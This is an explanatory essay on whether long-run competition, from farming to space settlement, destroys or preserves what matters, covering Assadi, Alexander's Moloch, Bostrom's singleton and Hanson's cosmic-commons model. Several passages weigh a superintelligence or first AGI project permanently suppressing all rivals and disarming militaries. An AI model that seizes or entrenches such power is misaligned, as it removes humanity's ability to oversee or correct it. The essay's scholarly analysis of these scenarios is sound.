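# Can Selfish Competition Produce Coordination That Preserves What Matters in the Long Run?

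## The question and the futures it concerns

Competition can transform a species, a market or a society without anyone deciding that it should. Writers in philosophy, economics and evolutionary theory have asked whether beings that compete for resources over a very long time come to cooperate, and whether the world they build together still contains the things people care about. One of their main historical examples is the rise of farming.

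*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a 2023 paper by Assadi from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes how farming replaced foraging. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. Population growth brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, and the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone on Earth lived as a farmer. Yet early farmers ate worse and suffered more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond, who popularised this account, called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because Stone Age people had no means of choosing between farming and foraging for the species as a whole.

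Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Assadi presents the idea that farmers spread by outnumbering foragers as a plausible reading of genetic evidence from Europe, and cites anthropological work for the poorer health. The claim that foragers would have refused farming if asked is an inference. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive in which people explain that they did not want to farm. The example still serves Assadi's purpose of showing how sensible local decisions could add up to a world that few of the people deciding would have picked.

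### What an evolutionary future is

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future must differ greatly and lastingly from the world the dominant actors would have brought about if they could have chosen before the competition began. Assadi asks what people would have chosen beforehand because competition can shape their tastes, so the people who live in such a future may be quite content with it.

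Competition that somebody set up deliberately does not create an evolutionary future. This excludes firms competing for customers under laws made for that purpose, and politicians competing for votes. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied counts as a chosen future. Assadi also sets extinction aside, while granting that many extinction risks come from the same failure to act together. The term is neutral, since an unchosen future might turn out to be good.

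Assadi describes two broad routes to it. Technology might stop advancing, in which case the practices that win at that level of technology could last indefinitely because no later revolution would upset them. Or competition might change what the competitors want, so that a later generation with the power to stop and choose would choose by altered values. For example, the owners of minds running on computers could copy and edit them, and over many rounds of copying, the minds best at their jobs would crowd out the rest and lose any traits that did not help. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such minds lose conscious experience because it brings no economic advantage. Similarly, space settlers who spend resources on anything besides making more settlers might gradually lose ground to those who do not.

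Modern life looks little like this. Most people live well above subsistence, and countries keep up practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Writers on the subject call this slack, meaning resources or freedom beyond what survival in competition demands. Assadi doubts that it will last. Incomes rise because economic output grows faster than population, but that growth must eventually slow if the laws of nature limit efficiency. Population could then catch up, very quickly if it includes minds that can be copied. Rapid technological change has also left little time for selection to act on institutions at any one level of technology, and a slowdown would provide that time. The population half of this argument is weaker, and Assadi calls it open to debate and recommends demographic work that disputes it.

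### The trap, in numbers

Natural selection and market rivalry are selfish optimising processes that spread whatever gains resources or copies, whether or not this benefits the whole. "Selfish" describes the process, not the motives of those caught up in it, so a village of generous people could still have pushed its neighbours off their land. Such a process works by selection. Competitors differ in ways that affect how much they gain, and those that gain more make up a larger share of the next round. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, is most interested in cases where winning makes it easier to win again, and leaves out contests decided by luck alone.

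The competitors can be genes, cells, organisms, groups, states or civilisations, and each of these is a level of competition. In the farming story, communities competed with each other, though the members of each community may have cooperated closely. Coordination means that agents act together to avoid an outcome that each wants to avoid but none can avoid alone.

Game theorists illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two prisoners in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both inform than if they both stay silent. The tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, has the same structure but involves a shared resource. Suppose Anna and Ben fish the same bay and each earns 6 a season. An extra boat brings its owner 4 more but depletes the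 stock by 6, a loss they share equally. The table gives Anna's earnings first, then Ben's.

| | Ben holds back | Ben adds a boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Anna adds a boat** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Ben holds back, Anna earns 7 by adding a boat and 6 by not adding one. If Ben adds a boat, she earns 4 by adding one too and 3 by not adding one. Each of them earns 1 more by adding a boat, whatever the other does, so both add one and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by holding back.

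The problem gets worse with more fishers. With *n* of them, adding a boat that brings its owner *b* and costs the group *c* benefits the owner whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, and harms the group whenever *b* is less than *c*. With ten fishers in the bay, the gain from adding a boat rises from 1 to 3.4 because the other nine now bear nine tenths of the damage, and if all ten add one, they still end up with 4 each. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes the general form of this problem as the multipolar trap, in which many competitors each sacrifice something they all value because whoever refuses loses.

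The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that people can escape such traps without the state managing the resource or enforcing private property in it, which Hardin had assumed were the only ways out. Assadi retells one of her cases, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at every spot. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

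Repetition also helps. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, recalls the textbook result that players who will never meet again should defect, while players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating. In the bay, if Ben will hold back only as long as Anna does, she gains 1 this season by adding a boat but loses 2 in every later season. She therefore does better by holding back as long as the chance of another season is greater than one in three.

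### Two questions

Whether selfish processes lead to coordination is a separate question from whether that coordination keeps what matters, but people who write about competition often move from the first to the second without distinguishing them.

Millidge is fairly hopeful about competition but still gives examples of cooperation with little that a moral philosopher would recognise as morality. In one, AI systems might read one another's internal states so well that cheating became impossible. They would cooperate almost perfectly, and a good part of human morality, which Millidge traces to the need to deter cheats, would fall away. In another, agents might have enough computing power to work out afresh each time whether to cooperate or defect. They might sustain something like a civilisation even though none of them held rules against stealing or killing as values. A way of life can also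 survive without cooperation. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean, kept theirs without any agreement with farmers because farmers could not yet cross the sea to reach them.

Carlsmith draws a related distinction, which he thinks Alexander's essay blurs. Coordination can stop competitors from wasting what they all value, but it does much less for good values that lose because a rival wants something else. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would leave both better off. But suppose one side consists of what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want to expand and consume resources for their own sake. Locusts lose nothing they value when they burn through a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so slowing down would not be a shared benefit.

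Most of these writers deliberately define "what matters" loosely. Carlsmith lists consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering and adequate reflection on the good itself, but says the list matters less than the point that power and goodness are different. Assadi leaves the quality of an evolutionary future to later work. Millidge gives kindness, charity, duty, honour, justice and piety as examples, and treats them as ways for societies to keep their members cooperating.

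This vagueness matters because the choice of list partly settles the answer. Curiosity and loyalty to allies are useful to a competitor, so anyone whose list centres on them will find competition fairly benign. Leisure is harder to defend on those grounds, and so is care for those who can offer nothing in return. Carlsmith objects in roughly this way to the hope that love will survive as a by-product of cooperation, because the incentive to be nice does not obviously extend to the weak. Carlsmith also assumes that a good future needs agents with some power who are trying to make it good, but admits that this is not obvious. Someone who thinks that good things arise as side effects of competition would reject that assumption.

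Assadi calls the bad outcome value erosion, a term credited to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It means the permanent and drastic loss of a civilisation's potential through competitive pressure. Even a pleasant future could be a drastic loss, because the best achievable future might be many times better. Assadi is concerned because fitness under selection and moral worth are different properties. They may well be correlated, since evolution produced much of the present world, which contains many good things, but it would be strange to assume that the correlation is perfect.

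### The range of futures

Some of the possible outcomes that recur in this debate need explanation. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. Conditions are defence-dominant when holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. The cosmic commons are the unclaimed resources of space, which go to whoever arrives first if no one enforces property rights. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race for these resources that leaves many used-up star systems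 behind.

| Future | Who decides | What happens to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Good singleton | One agency at the top, perhaps an elected one, with good aims | They cannot threaten its supremacy, but may live inside it and pursue their own goals |
| Bad singleton | One agency at the top, with bad aims | It suppresses them, and no outside power remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees |
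| Many powers bound by agreement | The powers jointly on what the agreement covers, each for itself on the rest | They survive, and all give up certain practices that would bring an advantage |
| Many powers behind strong defences | Each power within its own territory | They survive because conquest costs too much, and can ignore one another |
| Open competition that keeps some value | Nobody for the whole; selection sets the direction | The less competitive shrink, adapt or die out, though many kinds may persist side by side |
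| Burned cosmic commons | Nobody; the fastest settlers set the pace | They match that pace or fall behind the frontier |

Open competition and a burned commons are evolutionary futures in Assadi's sense. The other outcomes match the three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence.

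The boundaries between the rows are less sharp than they look in the table. Bostrom counts even a moral code that spreads everywhere as a singleton, if its followers enforce it and it guides the world towards common goals. By that definition, a strong enough agreement among many powers would also be a singleton, so some of the disagreement between people who favour a singleton and people who favour such an agreement is about words. Assadi finds the same ambiguity in history, and cannot say whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several.

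People still disagree substantively about how much control to accept. Carlsmith describes worry about competition as worry that the world has too little control. He also describes the obvious remedies, such as forbidding certain kinds of agent or limiting who may settle space, as frightening, because they could lead to tyranny or to a world that no longer learns anything.

### How the debate developed

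Hanson, an economist, announced his paper on the cosmic commons in March 1998. Bostrom took up the wider worry in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, on how evolutionary pressure might lead somewhere terrible. He also took it up in the note on singletons, published in a journal in 2006, which cites Hanson's model as one reason to want a singleton. Alexander's essay of July 2014 brought the subject to a much wider audience under the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. *Notes on Moloch*, a reader's summary, lists ten of the essay's examples, including farming, arms races and cancer. Assadi's paper followed in 2023. Since then much of the discussion has moved to a series of workshops about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's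 *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held the first on 14 July 2025. Carlsmith gave a keynote there on whether goodness can compete. Duvenaud wrote afterwards, in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, that still no one had proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. Millidge spoke at the next workshop, in San Diego that December. In their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the organisers had assumed that people would be able to control or align advanced AI, and asked what would follow. The call for applications to the third, held in Berkeley in May 2026, was *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*. It included the question of whether any stable arrangement preserves human values that do not help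 anyone compete.

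## The case that only a single authority can preserve what matters

Values that do not help anyone compete would be safest under a power with no competitors. Alexander reaches this view from everyday failures of cooperation and concludes by wanting a benevolent superintelligence to govern the universe. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues more guardedly that if evolution is heading toward a terrible outcome, only such a power, which he calls a singleton, could change its course.

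### Traps and what has held them back

The name Moloch comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch fills the world with misery that nobody wants. Alexander uses the name figuratively, to emphasize that nobody is in charge. He imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen might hate this arrangement, but it continues because the first to stop would be killed.

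That story explains how a bad arrangement can last. To explain how competition makes things worse, Alexander describes rats that reach an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until they number ten thousand, the most the island can feed. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of them die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that took it up again would die out. The surviving rats have lost their art without gaining any advantage over one another. This is a multipolar trap, and Alexander sees such traps throughout nature and society.

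The rats lose their art only because the island is full and art takes time away from finding food. Alexander admits that real evolution is less harsh, and he also describes milder traps that block improvements without killing anyone. For example, a scientist may avoid a statistical method they know is better because it produces fewer striking results and rivals still use the old one.

If traps are so common, why do people still have art, leisure and friendship? Alexander gives four reasons. The first is temporary surplus. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. The second is physical limits. A slave-owner who never let slaves sleep would get less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible must wait nine months for each. The third is that markets and elections reward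 those who give people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee grower who needs both local workers and American customers cannot let wages or quality fall too far. The fourth is coordination, through governments and also through guilds, religions and friendships that punish those who break the rules. He considers this the only good reason of the four.

The surplus is a form of slack, a term Alexander credits to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A common definition of slack is the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, and a philosopher asks in *Another look at slack* how a constraint could fail to bind. Economists would answer that a limit binds only those who would otherwise exceed it, so a spending cap of 100 doesn't bind someone who wants to spend 60.

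Alexander's *Studies On Slack* argues that some useful traits can evolve only with slack, or relief from competition. In its example, animals without eyes live on a planet where an eye needs three parts that are useless until all three are present. Each part takes rare mutations to evolve and makes the animal eat 1 per cent more. Under perfect competition, the descendants of any animal with one part die out before they can evolve the others. If disasters sometimes empty the land, leaving plenty for the survivors for a while, those descendants may last long enough to evolve eyes. With too little competition, however, eyes would give no advantage and would not spread.

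A species with some slack could therefore beat one without it, but no animal can take slack for itself, because it would fall behind its neighbours. Something above the individuals has to provide it. Universities, for example, give researchers tenure, and Japan's post-war tariffs protected its carmakers until they could outdo American ones. One reader objected that slack does not direct evolution. With hundreds of thousands of possible directions for change, animals that drifted at random would almost never evolve an eye. Universities and governments also eventually benefited from the slack they gave, which gives them no reason to protect leisure or kindness that will never benefit them.

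### Why Alexander wants a gardener

Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Drugs and tracking devices could remove some of the limits on exploiting slaves, and robots that need no sleep could remove the rest. Minds that copy themselves would use up any surplus. A coffee grower with a picking machine no longer has to please workers, and if machines did all the work, most people would have no wages, so businesses would not have to please them as customers either. The internet helps people to organise, but technology also improves propaganda and allows trade that no authority can trace or stop. Coordination works only if those who cooperate hold most of the force, and a hostile superintelligence would have more force than they do.

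These examples show that technology could remove each restraint, but not that it will do so faster than people can build new ones. Millidge also objects that competition produced many of the values that Alexander wants to protect from it.

Alexander also considers whether one society could isolate itself, keeping out dangerous ideas and refusing to develop dangerous technology. Neighbours that did neither could overwhelm it with their armies, diseases, goods or beliefs. It would have to spend more and more on its defences, start competing as they do, or collapse. A monarch might escape this pressure, having already won every contest and so having no need to sacrifice anything to win another, but the country would then depend on one person's whims. Readers of the essay also pointed out that real monarchs must keep competing for the support of generals and officials. Alexander sees no good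 answer among human governments to the trade-off between tyranny and failed coordination.

Alexander therefore looks beyond them to what he calls a gardener, a power that tends the whole universe for the sake of human values. People might build a machine more intelligent than themselves, which could quickly design a better one, and so on. The first machine to go through this process might get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress every rival. If it shared human values, the things people care about could flourish without having to win any competition, but if it had other goals, it would destroy those things permanently. His argument also depends on the lead being large, and he thinks humanity would be doomed if several such machines emerged together.

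### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has already led from simple cells to conscious, reasoning people. He calls this view Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Past progress may have been luck, which survivors are badly placed to detect, and even if it wasn't luck, it might not continue. Bostrom focuses on futures in which life keeps becoming more complex while everything of value disappears, and leaves aside sudden extinction and collapse.

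One of them begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Uploads make copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload that seldom does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module when it needs one. Later it might rent a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those that rent.

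The result could be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious in it. In a later book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared it to "a Disneyland with no children", a passage Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). Bostrom objects that these machines would feel nothing, not that they would have replaced biological humans, since a mind on silicon could matter just as much. People value companies and states only for what they do for the people in them, and a world made up only of such structures would have no one left to benefit.

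Bostrom acknowledges that outsourcing might not lead to unconsciousness. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module that developed alongside it, so the most efficient arrangement might still resemble a human mind. He compares this to the economist Ronald Coase's question of why firms do some work themselves when they could buy everything from outside. But he sees no strong reason to expect human-like minds to remain the best design once engineers no longer have to build with neurons.

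Bostrom's other future does not depend on any view about consciousness. Workers remain aware, but competition favours endless, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, friendship and sport disappear because they take time away from work. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and he sees no guarantee that it will always help.

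### Why present comfort may not last

Like Assadi, Bostrom doubts that present slack will last. He argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that selection has not yet adapted them to their current conditions. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity. Few do, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stood still, people would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or a dislike of contraception. Culture could produce the same change sooner. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children on average.

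Bostrom (2009) recounts an older version of this worry. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never escape poverty for long, because higher incomes would let them raise more children until food ran short again. Bostrom argues that incomes have instead risen for two centuries because people wanted few children and human reproduction is slow. Uploads would remove the second limit on population growth. A copy is an adult from the moment it starts running, so a population of uploads might double within days.

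Space would not provide enough resources to keep up with unchecked population growth. Bostrom notes that if settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, they would gain resources at a rate that grows roughly as *t*², where *t* is the time since they set out. Their total resources would grow as *t*³, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Suppose, for example, that the population doubles only once a century, and that there is about one unit of resources and one settler after the first year.

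| Years since setting out | Resources | Population | Resources per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | About 1,000 | About 1 million |
| 3,500 | 43 billion | 34 billion | About 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | About 10³⁰ | Less than a billionth of a billionth |

For thousands of years the settlers would seem to have refuted Malthus. Slower doubling would delay the reversal but not prevent it.

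Hanson makes a similar calculation about income in *This is the Dream Time*, from which Alexander takes a name for the present age of plenty. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Hanson concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. Alexander and Bostrom want something close to such controls. Hanson, however, expects these descendants to be basically happy, and thinks they will remember our era as one of harmful delusions made possible by wealth. Alexander disagrees sharply, and in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* predicts that minds able to edit themselves would lose love, family and art under such pressure.

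The arithmetic proves that population cannot keep growing exponentially, but laws could stop the growth before poverty does. Individual restraint is less reliable, since those who choose not to copy themselves will soon be far outnumbered by those who do. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, begins with six ways humanity might avoid living at subsistence level, and warns against calling any distant outcome inevitable just because one cannot think of more exceptions.

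### Play and art as signals

Ancestral humans danced, joked and decorated themselves without a modern surplus. Many biologists explain such behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as evidence of health. Perhaps art, play and even consciousness will survive because they show others that an individual has ability or resources to spare.

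Bostrom cannot rule this out but gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Advanced minds might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Even now, a bank considering a loan looks at the applicant's accounts and largely ignores an expensive watch. In the future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly.

Even if costly signals survive, they may not be worth having. At Kwakiutl ceremonies in the American Northwest, chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence can also be a signal. Bostrom's doubts considerably weaken the hope that costly signals will preserve what matters, but they don't rule out signals that an auditor could not replace. An auditor might confirm that someone is wealthy, but would find it much harder to check whether that person would be loyal in an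 unprecedented situation.

### Changing what is fit

Bostrom uses the word eudaemonic, from the Greek for flourishing, for agents who remain conscious and spend some of their time on worthwhile activities for their own sake. They compete with fitness-maximisers, who do only what helps them spread. He argues that being fitter would not make agents deserve to inherit the world. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, but that would not be a good result.

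Eudaemonic agents could lose everything they own to their rivals and die out. Or they could keep all they have while others claim the rest of the universe, so that their share shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom regards even the second outcome as a disaster because the lost resources could have supported many more worthwhile lives. He is less sure that extinction would follow. Unlike competing plants, intelligent agents can bargain, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in a war. If technology allowed permanent, verifiable commitments, their allies could never abandon them. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and creating one without a war would be safer.

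Engineers could make copying almost perfectly accurate, but fitness-maximisers could still appear because minds also change as they learn, mature and combine with others. Preventing all such change would require a static society, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. It would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

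The remaining option is to change the conditions that determine which agents are fit, as laws and customs already do in every society. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing than ban it, and would use subsidies to support eudaemonic minds. Suppose renting a module saves an upload 10 on one task and 3 on another, and the tax is 4 per task. The upload would outsource the first task and do the second itself, so society would keep the most valuable uses of outsourcing. Other kinds of agent could still exist. Unconscious robots might even own property, provided they increased the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

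Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect such a future, even though people who care about it could pay for it themselves. Powerful fitness-maximisers might steal from the others or get laws passed in their favour. Eudaemonic agents might gradually change their values, or have descendants who do not share them. And if a million people want flourishing minds to exist in the distant future, each can reason that one contribution will make no difference and spend the money on something else.

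A single country could introduce Bostrom's taxes, but it would then produce less than rivals that did not, and selection would resume between countries. It might repeal the taxes in advance because it expected to fall behind. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could survive while producing less than it might. Bostrom adds that it could prevent arms races, a wasteful race for space, and the extreme inequality that would follow if one group gained an overwhelming technological lead. It could do all this while interfering very little in daily life.

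Bostrom's argument is conditional. He asserts that freely copying minds would outgrow any economy, that some people would choose to copy themselves, and that no local power could hold out in the long run. But he argues for agnosticism about whether the default course of evolution is bad, saying there is no strong reason to believe either that it is or that it is not. He writes that fitness-maximisers would prevail over eudaemonic agents, but adds that this is true by assumption. The dispute therefore depends on whether worthwhile activities will be a handicap, and for how long. The claim that no local power could hold out is also weaker than it looks, because a country that produces less than its neighbours loses territory only if they can take it without excessive losses. Bostrom could reply that such a country would still miss its share of unclaimed space.

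### What a singleton would have to do

A singleton would have to arise before competition had removed the people who wanted it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. He expects surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make it harder. Disasters may also help, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But human organisation took thousands of years to grow this way, which may be too slow if uploads can double their numbers in days. Early space settlers could also move out of a singleton's reach, so Bostrom suggests that it might delay wide settlement until it could ensure that colonists and their descendants would want to obey its basic laws.

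A single authority might also emerge much more quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. The project would decide whom its systems obey. If those systems soon led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military, prevent others from catching up and claim the resources of space. This depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, and Forethought says nobody knows whether it will be. A private company is the least likely to get so far because its own government could take control of it. Other countries could also resist a project led by one government, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

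A singleton that arose in a race like this would start with the winner's aims, and Bostrom warns that tyranny or stagnation under a bad singleton could last indefinitely. Forethought tentatively prefers a coalition of democratic governments, because its members could oppose any member that turned authoritarian. It also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. Otherwise a country could take over by creating digital citizens faster than the others, which would restart the population race within the coalition. These safeguards make it less likely that one person will rule everyone, but they do less to ensure that the coalition has good aims, since many voters can share a mistake.

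The singleton would then have to keep its aims. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill describes how an AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would train it to understand and uphold the text, store copies of the system in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check that its successors still shared its goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution. Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard for individuals. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could give a trusted copy the power to undo any change that its earlier self would have rejected.

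These methods would preserve bad aims just as well as good ones. Forethought therefore recommends that the first arrangement be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. In the meantime the coalition would need enough power to stop any rival from emerging, so no outside power could force it to renegotiate.

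## The case that settling space becomes a destructive race

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson considers what space settlers would do if no singleton restrained them and nobody could enforce laws on them once they had left. He concludes that settlers at the frontier would eventually value little except staying there, and would use up the resources that best support rapid growth as they went.

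### Seeds and oases

Hanson describes space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars, that hold usable resources. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches new seeds towards oases farther out. A seed only has to carry what a colony needs to start growing, which need not include people.

The argument makes six assumptions. Colonists' values vary, or change over generations, so selection can favor some values over others. Colonies are independent enough to act on those values. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to land takes possession. Nothing travels faster than light. Technology has matured, so nobody gets ahead by inventing a better engine. Finally, the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier before the colonists meet settlers from elsewhere.

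Hanson keeps the mathematics manageable by assuming that oases are all alike and evenly spread, that seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, and that colonists will take any gamble that leaves them better off on average. When he later allows for different kinds of oasis, the colonists at the very edge pick the best kind and otherwise behave as before.

Settling space can become a race even if no colonist wants to win one. If a colony stays at its star, even for excellent reasons, its descendants will not be at the frontier, and the colonists who are there will not share its reasons for staying.

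### Why the frontier moves as fast as it can

Hanson measures a colony's success by *G*, the number of seeds it can expect to deliver safely to the next oases:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

*R* is the resources the colony has built up when it launches, minus what its launch facilities used. *C* is the amount of resources each seed takes. *A* is the average number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip. For example, a colony with 1 million units of resources can launch 1,000 seeds that take 1,000 units each. If one in 200 survives, *G* is 5.

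Colonists can change these quantities, but each change has a drawback. Waiting longer at an oasis increases *R* but delays the next generation. Flying farther covers more ground but increases *A*, because more seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to make. The frontier advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance covered by each hop and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, including growth and flight.

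Under Hanson's frontier condition, colonists at the edge maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. Suppose every colony at the edge had five surviving offspring. Some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and accept fewer survivors. As long as they averaged more than one, their line would grow while pulling ahead of the others, and their descendants would become the new edge. This could repeat until no surplus was left to trade for speed. At a stable frontier *G* is therefore exactly 1, which means that an average of one seed per colony founds another colony, however many are launched.

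Slower colonists fall behind and reach oases that others have already taken or stripped, which slows them further, though they don't necessarily die out.

### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from Hanson. Suppose a seed lands with one unit of resources, which grow continuously at 10 per cent a year. Seeds cost 1,000 units each, travel at half the speed of light, and are lost at a rate of 5 per cent per light-year. A colony replaces itself when

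*e*^(0.1*s*) = 1,000 × *e*^(0.05*x*)

where *s* is the number of years it spends growing and *x* is the length of the hop in light-years. Solving for *s* gives about 69 + 0.5*x* years. The flight takes another 2*x* years, so a generation lasts 69 + 2.5*x* years.

| Length of hop | Seeds launched per colony | Years growing | Years in flight | Frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1.6 | 74 | 20 | 0.11 of light speed |
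| 100 light-years | 148 | 119 | 200 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 light-years | 5 × 10²¹ | 569 | 2,000 | 0.39 |

Longer hops are faster because each colony needs 69 years to recover the resources one seed requires, and a longer hop spreads that delay over more distance. The speed can approach 40% of the speed of light but never reach it.

Growth cannot continue at 10 per cent a year forever. In the last row, a colony would have to turn one unit of resources into about 5 × 10²⁴, and its oasis would run short long before that. If growth never slowed, colonists would always do better by aiming farther, so no hop length would be best. Suppose instead that growth drops to 2 per cent a year after the first century. The best plan is then to launch when growth slows and fly about 62 light-years, which gives a frontier speed of 0.28. A hop of 100 light-years would require 195 years of growth and reduce the speed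 to 0.25.

Hanson proves more generally that if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, colonists at the edge don't launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow. He suggests that the first settlers to leave our solar system might follow the same rule if they wanted their descendants to keep up. They would then stay home until economic growth, which has sped up over history, began to slow.

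The example also shows how colonies that hold back fall behind. Suppose some colonies making hops of 100 light-years use a little of their resources for art or leisure, so that their resources grow at 9 per cent a year while everyone else's grow at 10 per cent. Their speed falls only from 0.313 to 0.301 of light speed, but after 100,000 years they are about 1,250 light-years behind.

Tougher seeds, by contrast, help a great deal. If engineers halved the loss rate, a colony making 100-light-year hops would need to launch only 12 seeds for one to survive, instead of 148. Hanson similarly argues that, at the frontier, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are as valuable as a trillion ordinary ones.

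How much colonists would have to sacrifice for extra speed and how many generations the race would last are separate questions. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that settlers in Hanson's model make short hops, so the race takes many generations. Selection would have much less time to work if settlers could reach most of their destinations in a few launches.

### Evidence from living frontiers

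Biologists have seen selection of this kind at the edges of expanding populations. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on invasive species, describes a process called spatial sorting. The animals that travel farthest end up at the front, where they breed with one another and pass on the traits that got them there. Cane toads in Australia evolved longer legs and greater endurance, and their invasion became four times as fast over eight decades.

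In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread across identical laboratory landscapes and disrupted spatial sorting in some populations. After ten generations, the populations in which sorting continued had spread 8.9 per cent farther than the others.

These studies support Hanson's central mechanism but also show complications his model leaves out. Toads at the front have fewer offspring than toads farther back. Populations at the front are often small, so harmful mutations can spread by chance. Haubrock and colleagues describe fronts that stall as a result. The beetle populations that underwent sorting also varied far more in how they spread, whereas Hanson expects colonists at the edge to converge on nearly the same strategy. Advanced colonists might avoid harmful mutations by copying themselves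 exactly, but this would also remove much of the variation that selection needs.

### What the settlers leave behind

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so Hanson looks closely at colonists who fall back through bad luck. They find many oases occupied, so they stay longer at each one, accept poorer oases, and put more resources into finding out which are still free. When Hanson holds seed toughness fixed, they also launch more seeds at lower speeds. Each generation falls farther behind, but they won't accept growth below a certain rate. If they still have their ancestors' values, they would rather chase the frontier than settle down and build a lasting civilisation.

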